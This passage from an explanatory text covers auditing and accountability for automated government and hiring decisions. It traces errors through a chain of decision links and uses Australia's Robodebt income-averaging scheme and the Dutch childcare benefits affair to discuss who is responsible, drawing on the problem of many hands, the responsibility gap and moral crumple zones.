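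Companies pay their financial auditors too, so payment alone doesn't discredit an audit. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022) recommends formally evaluating algorithm auditors, possibly with accreditation, and disclosing the main findings so that other experts can check them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, tested changes to pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories no longer chose their auditors, who received a fixed fee from a central fund and faced random checks. The auditors reported more honestly, and the factories polluted less. A city could try the same arrangement for audits of hiring software.

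Critics of the New York audits also object that the required numbers are too narrow because they ignore disability and age. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), by practising auditors, addresses this by adding a governance review and a risk assessment to the impact ratio. This would probably catch an employer that did not know how its tool worked. A fixed number has some value because anyone can recalculate it, whereas the broader audit relies more on the auditor's judgement. That makes results harder to compare between employers and the choice of auditor more important.

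The lack of any duty to act on findings is harder to defend. Trained students could rarely find the published reports, which weakens the argument that publication lets job seekers avoid biased employers. Other discrimination laws still apply, but the threat of them gives employers a reason to hide bad results. A compulsory pass mark of 0.8 would be a poor solution, since an employer could meet it while treating equally qualified people differently. A better rule would require someone with the power to suspend the tool to answer each serious finding publicly within a fixed time.

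### What each view would have auditors examine

On the view that automated systems replace human judgement, auditors should compare a system with the people it replaced, using later outcomes and the same groups. Amsterdam did this with its caseworkers. New York's law requires no ratios for human recruiters, so an employer's reported ratio of 0.75 doesn't show whether its system did better or worse than the recruiters it replaced. If their ratio was 0.60, the system was an improvement. An auditor with this view would consider 93% agreement with the home-care assessors nearly irrelevant.

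On the encoding view, that agreement is a reason to investigate further, because it suggests that the model now encodes the assessors' habits. Auditors would read the handbook, the contracts and the minutes of the meeting where the target was chosen, and ask who approved each part. They would also calculate the impact ratio for the assessors' old files. If that ratio was also 0.70, deleting the deduction from the model would correct only part of the problem, since some of those assessors may still be visiting applicants and filling in the forms.

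## Tracing an error back to people and policies

An audit can show that a system treats some people wrongly without showing which human choice caused the error. To trace the error, an investigator starts from one wrong outcome and works backwards through the choices that led to it.

### Seven links

The chain behind an automated decision has up to seven links. The examples here come from the home-care agency's third system, which predicts hospital admissions.

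| Link | What people settle there | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | What the law allows or requires | The statute under which the agency rations care |
| Policy choice | The aim and the budget | Care should keep people out of hospital |
| Specification | The policy in exact terms | An analyst defines what counts as an admission |
| Target and data | What the model predicts, and from which records | Admissions within twelve months, from old files |
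| Threshold | The score at which the outcome changes | 10% for ten hours, 25% for twenty |
| Deployment | Where the system runs, on whom and with what staff | The software sets hours for all new applicants |
| Case review | Who can change a single outcome | A reviewer checks scores close to 10% |

A points table has no target, so its chain is shorter. In any system, a fault at an early link affects every later one unless somebody notices it. If a policy is illegal, programmers who translate it perfectly into code will produce software that breaks the law every time.

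### Replaying a case

An investigator can find out which links mattered by replaying the case. She first runs the original facts through the original version of the system to check that she gets the same outcome. Then she reruns the case once for each link, correcting only that link, and notes which corrections change the outcome.

The 81-year-old woman got no care because the model gave her an 8% chance of admission. Suppose the investigator checks her diagnoses and hospital records against her doctor's and finds them accurate, so there are no facts to correct. She would get ten hours if the threshold were 5%, and twenty if the model's target were the assessors' past allocations. The investigator should therefore question the people who chose the threshold and the target.

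Replay can't show that they chose badly. A threshold of 5% implies that a wrongful refusal is nineteen times as bad as a wrongful grant, and somebody would have to defend that ratio too. Like an auditor, the investigator needs an outside standard to call a choice a fault.

Correcting one link at a time can also miss errors when fixing any one of them alone wouldn't change the outcome. Suppose a man scores 2 points under the agency's points table and needs 4 to get care. His assessor wrongly recorded that he dresses himself, and a programmer left out reminders, which in this case the handbook clearly included. Each error lowered his score by one point. If the investigator corrects either error alone, he has 3 points and still gets nothing, so she might conclude that neither mattered. If she corrects both, he gets ten hours. To be sure of finding such errors, she would have to try every combination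 of corrections. For seven links that means 128 runs, which is easy for a points table but impractical if many of the runs require a newly trained model.

Case review is the hardest step to replay because nobody can reproduce a reviewer's thinking. The investigator can instead give the file to ten other reviewers who don't know how the case turned out. If only one of them would have changed the system's decision, it is hard to blame the original reviewer for accepting it.

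### The records an investigator needs

To replay a decision, the agency needs the exact version of the rule it used on the day, including its settings and any trained weights. It also needs the facts as the system received them, because replaying a file that staff have since corrected would test a different case. The agency should keep a log of who changed the rule, when and why. It should also record who approved each link and what that person had read, such as legal advice or test results. Arkansas could not have supplied all of this, because it had lost the data behind its home-care hours.

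*Accountable Algorithms* (Joshua Kroll and colleagues, 2017) describes how an agency can keep a rule secret while proving that it applied it. Before deciding any cases, the agency publishes a cryptographic commitment, a string of characters calculated from the rule. Nobody can work out the rule from the string, but if the agency later substitutes a different rule, it won't match the string. A zero-knowledge proof then lets outsiders verify that a particular decision followed the committed rule without seeing the rule. These checks would catch an agency that secretly treated one applicant differently, but not one that applied the same unlawful rule to everybody.

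Jatinder Singh, Jennifer Cobbe and Chris Norval's *Decision Provenance* (2019) concentrates on data that move between systems and organisations. It proposes recording where each item of data came from, what happened to it and where it went next. If a clerk attached the wrong hospital records to a man's file, an investigator could use the provenance record to trace the error back to the clerk. She could also trace it forward to every other decision based on that file, which the agency must do to repair all the damage.

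In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) argue that an explanation of a model often contains too little about the wider process for a regulator to judge whether a decision was lawful. They would divide that process into technical and organisational elements, from before the decision to after it, and identify the records a reviewer needs for each. Of the three approaches, theirs covers the most links between an error and the people and policies behind it. An investigator won't find in the software the legal advice or the reason for choosing a target, so she needs meeting minutes as well as the code.

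### How Robodebt produced false debts

Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering supposed overpayments of welfare benefits, began with pilots in 2015 and ran for four years. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), a law blog's reproduction of the official inquiry's overview, explains how it worked. By law, a person's benefit depended on their actual income each fortnight. The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits, obtained the income figures that employers had reported to the tax office, often as one total for the year. Software compared these figures with the income the person had declared. If the person did not explain a discrepancy, the software spread the employer's total evenly over the period it covered.

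Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and lawfully claims benefits for the next 13 while earning nothing. In this example, her benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar she earns above A$150 a fortnight.

```
averaged income   = (13 × A$2,000) / 26        = A$1,000 a fortnight
benefit reduction = (A$1,000 − A$150) × 50%    = A$425 a fortnight
false debt        = 13 × A$425                 = A$5,525
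```

She declared everything correctly and owes nothing. The department would demand A$6,077.50, including the 10% penalty it could add. Replaying her case gives these results.

| Link | Correction | Debt |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Count income in the fortnight she earned it | None |
| Policy choice | Treat tax data as a reason to inquire, not as proof | None |
| Specification | Check that the code carries out the averaging correctly | A$5,525 |
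| Target and data | Get the exact dates of her job from the employer | None |
| Threshold | Examine only the files with the largest discrepancies | None, if hers isn't selected |
| Deployment | Make sure the letter reaches her, and she confirms the yearly total | A$5,525 |
| Case review | Have an officer obtain her payslips first | None |

The Royal Commission found that people logged on and confirmed the employer's figure because it was their true income for the year. Nobody warned them that the department would then average it.

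Several corrections remove this woman's debt, so a second case helps distinguish between them. A casual worker earns A$2,000 every other fortnight and claims benefits in between. Exact job dates don't help him, because his job lasted all year and his average is still A$1,000 a fortnight. Payslips help only if he or his employer still has them. The department was pursuing debts up to five years old, but its website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Only the first two corrections reliably protect both people, and both follow from the legal requirement to use actual fortnightly income.

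Averaging was also the usual method. By 27 January 2017 the department had based debts on averaging for 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

### Who proposed, approved and defended averaging

Human Services employees conceived the scheme in 2014, when the government was looking for savings. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) reports that an assistant director, Tenille Collins, objected that nobody had tested the idea with policy, legal or outside experts. A director, Jason Ryman, shared her reservations but felt time pressure to go ahead.

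A second department, Social Services, was responsible for benefits policy. Its in-house lawyers advised in late 2014 that averaging might be inconsistent with the law, and its policy staff warned that debts calculated this way might be wrong. In February 2015 Human Services told the ministers concerned, Marise Payne and Scott Morrison, that Social Services believed the scheme would need new legislation. Morrison, then minister for social services and later prime minister, agreed on 20 February that officials should develop the proposal and work on the legal changes.

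By 3 March officials had drafted a version for cabinet that did not mention averaging. They wrote that no legislation was needed and, falsely, that the department would assess income as before. A cabinet committee approved it on 25 March. The expected gross savings had fallen only from A$1.2 billion to A$1.1 billion, and the number of cases was the same. The Royal Commission therefore did not find it credible that anyone closely involved thought averaging had been dropped, or that legislation was no longer needed for some other reason. A lawful version would have required parliament to retrospectively change the basis on which people had already received benefits.

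The media ran many stories about false debts in December 2016 and January 2017. A lawyer at Social Services then advised that the department could use averaging "as a last resort", but cited no statute or case in support. Officials gave this advice to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who was investigating. The Royal Commission later accused the human services minister, Alan Tudge, of using the media to discourage criticism, the Goulburn Post reports. The commission also said his colleague Christian Porter should at least have asked his department for any legal advice it held.

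When the Ombudsman asked for earlier advice, they supplied the 2014 document and said Human Services had since changed the process to let people correct the figures, but the plan had always allowed corrections. In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme complied with the law. The scheme continued until after September 2019, when the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, found that parts of the averaging process were unlawful.

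### What followed for the officials

The Royal Commission reported in July 2023 and referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission in a sealed chapter. The anti-corruption body at first declined to investigate because it thought it was unlikely to find significant new evidence, according to IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won’t pursue Robodebt referrals*. Its inspector then found that the commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest, and the body reconsidered its decision. It published the resulting report, *Operation Myrtleford*, in March 2026, drawing on evidence from more than 40 witnesses.

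The investigation found serious corrupt conduct by two of the six. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, told Social Services officials in February 2015 that the revised proposal would not involve averaging, although he intended it to. Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. Both have retired. The commission did not refer either to prosecutors, because it had too little admissible evidence. Key admissions came from its own investigation and can't be used in a criminal trial.

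It found no corrupt conduct by Morrison, by Kathryn Campbell, the former head of Human Services, or by the other two. The Australian Public Service Commission had separately found in 2024 that 12 current and former officials, including Campbell, breached the public service's code of conduct a total of 97 times.

The two inquiries disagreed most sharply about Morrison. The Royal Commission found that he should have asked why a legal obstacle had disappeared within weeks. The National Anti-Corruption Commission replied that the proposal was one of 51 in his portfolio's budget submission and that ministers had to rely on the department heads who signed off on the proposals. It also accepted evidence that compliance officers had long used averaging as a last resort.

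Morrison welcomed the report in his *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* (2026), saying it demonstrated that his evidence about this practice was not untrue. This slightly overstates the finding, because the commission accepted that the practice existed but chose not to decide whether anyone had told him about it before cabinet approved the scheme.

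The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) concluded that if anyone had sought competent independent legal advice before the cabinet decision, the scheme would very probably not have gone ahead without new legislation, if at all. It recommended that departments attach such advice to proposals, and the government says it has made this change. It also recommended that officials document the assumptions behind projected savings, and that they finalise draft legal advice within three months or record why they did not.

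Openness about the systems themselves has improved less. In October 2025, Australia's information commissioner reviewed 23 agencies with legal power to automate decisions and found that only four disclosed doing so, according to IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems*. A person who doesn't know that software was involved in a decision is unlikely to ask for the software's records.

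### What followed for claimants

Claimants got money before anyone had established which officials knew what. In the 2020 settlement of a class action, the government agreed to repay more than A$720 million, drop A$400 million in unlawful demands and pay A$112 million in compensation to 400,000 people, according to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt*. The compensation averages A$280 per person. The Royal Commission linked the scheme to at least three suicides.

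Bernard Murphy, the judge who approved the settlement in 2021, called Robodebt a "massive failure of public administration". He thought ministers and senior officials should have known that averaging was unreliable, but saw little evidence that they actually knew the scheme was unlawful. The claimants appealed after the Royal Commission obtained documents and testimony that they had lacked. iTnews' *Gov offers another $475m compensation for Robodebt victims* reports that in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, subject to the Federal Court's approval. This is more than four times the original compensation, so evidence about who knew what can greatly increase what victims receive, even if nobody goes to prison.

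### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded back their childcare benefits, mostly before 2019. Software helped to choose whom to check, but officials and judges applied the rule that ruined families. From 2013, the tax authority used a model trained on past cases to select risky applications for manual checks. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that the model's use of applicants' nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) adds that the officials who checked these applications were not told why the model had flagged them.

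The amounts came from an "all or nothing" reading of the law. Suppose a family has childcare costs of €10,000 and receives 90% of them, €9,000, but can prove it paid only €9,500. Under a proportionate reading, it was entitled to 90% of €9,500, or €8,550, and owes €450, but under the "all or nothing" reading it owes the full €9,000.

Replaying the case with one change at a time separates the discriminatory selection of families from the disproportionate reading of the law. If the tax authority had removed nationality from the model, it would have checked different families, but any family it caught with the same missing receipt would still have owed €9,000. If it had read the law proportionately, the family would have owed €450, even after a discriminatory selection. The largest debts therefore came from how the authority read the law, which an investigator who looked only at the model would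 have missed.

The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, also upheld the strict reading until October 2019 and later admitted that it had done so for too long. A parliamentary committee blamed ministers, officials, judges and parliament itself in *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020). The government resigned in January 2021, but its prime minister, Mark Rutte, returned to office after the next election. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority.

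### Many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this difficulty the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, and in such different ways, that it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson rejects two common answers, blaming the person at the top and blaming everyone. He would ask whether each official's acts or omissions contributed to the harm, and whether the official acted knowingly and freely. On his account, officials can't excuse themselves by saying that someone else would have done the same.

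The dispute about Morrison is partly about which kind of responsibility matters. The Royal Commission relied on cabinet rules under which ministers take full responsibility for the advice they bring. The anti-corruption investigators asked about personal honesty, which is closer to Thompson's test. A minister can owe parliament an answer for something he didn't know. But the investigators' account of how cabinet worked is troubling in itself. Ministers paid little attention to the attached proposals. They relied on the finance department's summaries and on the signatures of department heads, who relied on their staff. If everyone may trust the previous signature, an official who misleads a colleague early on can mislead everyone who signs afterwards.

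Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, applied the problem of many hands to computers in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). She lists it as one of four barriers to accountability. The others are that people treat bugs as inevitable, that they use the computer as a scapegoat, and that software companies claim ownership of their products while disclaiming liability for them. Colorado's miscoded benefit rules are an example of the barrier created by bugs. Robodebt had bugs too, such as counting earnings twice when employers' names didn't match, but fixing them would have left the averaging in place. One of Nissenbaum's remedies is strict liability, under which a producer pays for harm whether or not anyone proves negligence.

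### The responsibility gap

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argues that people are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can know what it will do and have enough control over it. A machine that keeps learning follows rules that its makers didn't write and can't predict. If it causes harm, he concludes, neither the maker nor the operator meets these conditions, so nobody is responsible.

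Critics reply that people still decide whether to use such a machine. Deborah Johnson argues in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that any gap would result from human choices about how to design systems and assign responsibility for them. Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), holds that existing ways of holding people responsible are flexible enough to cover these cases. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci take a middle position in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), separating blame from other forms of responsibility that can be lost, such as a public official's duty to explain a decision.

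The replies only partly answer Matthias in the home-care case. Nobody at the agency could have predicted the weights in the hospital model, but the manager knew this and could have tested the model on people who live alone before using it. If she didn't, she is responsible for taking that risk with other people's care. If she tested it carefully and it still failed in a way nobody could have expected, blaming her would be unfair, as Matthias argues. Even then, the agency can explain what happened and restore the hours.

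Robodebt does not fit his argument at all. It relied mainly on a division that anyone could do on paper, and lawyers had warned about it before the scheme began. Officials avoided responsibility for years even though no machine learning was involved. This suggests that organisations should deal with the problem of many hands before they worry about unpredictable models.

### The moral crumple zone

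The person operating a system is much easier to find than the people who designed it. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares operators to a car's crumple zone, the part that absorbs the force of a crash. The operator takes the blame despite having had little control over what happened, and this protects the system and the people behind it. Elish's examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009. In both, she argues, public accounts emphasized the operators' mistakes more than the design of the systems they were using.

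A home-care reviewer who approves the decision to refuse care to the 81-year-old woman could end up in the same position. The reviewer's name is on the file, and her manager can say that a person checked it. The chain gives her a defence if she can show that she had only two minutes to review the case, no access to the woman and no authority to change the threshold. It doesn't excuse a reviewer who had the time and authority but never opened the file.

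Robodebt's designers wanted as few operators as possible, and they left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. With hardly any staff between the software and the claimants, much of the blame fell on the claimants. They had to disprove debts that the department had not proved, and ministers described the scheme as recovering money from the undeserving. Claimants didn't operate anything, so this extends Elish's idea, but the effect was similar.

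### Where each view puts responsibility

On the encoding view, an investigator looks for the people whose earlier decisions the software applies. In Robodebt, this led to the officials who planned the income averaging. But the data and methods also came from people who never foresaw the scheme. Employers had reported annual pay for tax purposes, and compliance officers had averaged a few people's incomes after other inquiries failed. Blaming them all for the false debts would spread the blame so widely that it would mean little.

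Some officials defended themselves with a form of the encoding view. Ryman and a colleague told investigators that they saw no difference in principle between the software's averaging and the compliance officers' older practice. Both inquiries accepted that they believed this. But officers had normally looked for payslips and contacted employers before averaging, and often had the claimant's agreement. The software copied the last step of the old practice without the search that had justified it. The encoding view therefore needs a further rule that whoever puts an old decision to a new use must answer for the new use and for whatever they left out.

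On the replacement view, the investigator asks who put the new system into service. That is a simpler question, but in Robodebt one department ran the software and another was responsible for the law, so each could blame the other. Software can't repay a debt or explain itself to a court, so a claimant may have nobody to hold responsible unless the law makes the deploying organisation answerable, for example by treating a program's decisions as the minister's own.

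Holding an organisation responsible requires different evidence from blaming individuals. An organisation can owe a refund as soon as someone shows that its decision was wrong, whatever its officials knew. Australia's employment department, for example, could repay people for its unlawful cancellations without first deciding which team was at fault. Blame for individuals should depend on what they knew and could have changed, which takes much longer to establish.

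Making a public agency pay is not enough by itself, because the money comes from taxpayers. The people who approved Robodebt did not fund the A$475 million. An agency that names an official for each link in the chain of decisions before launch, and records what that official read, gives its staff a personal reason to question a proposal while they can still stop it.
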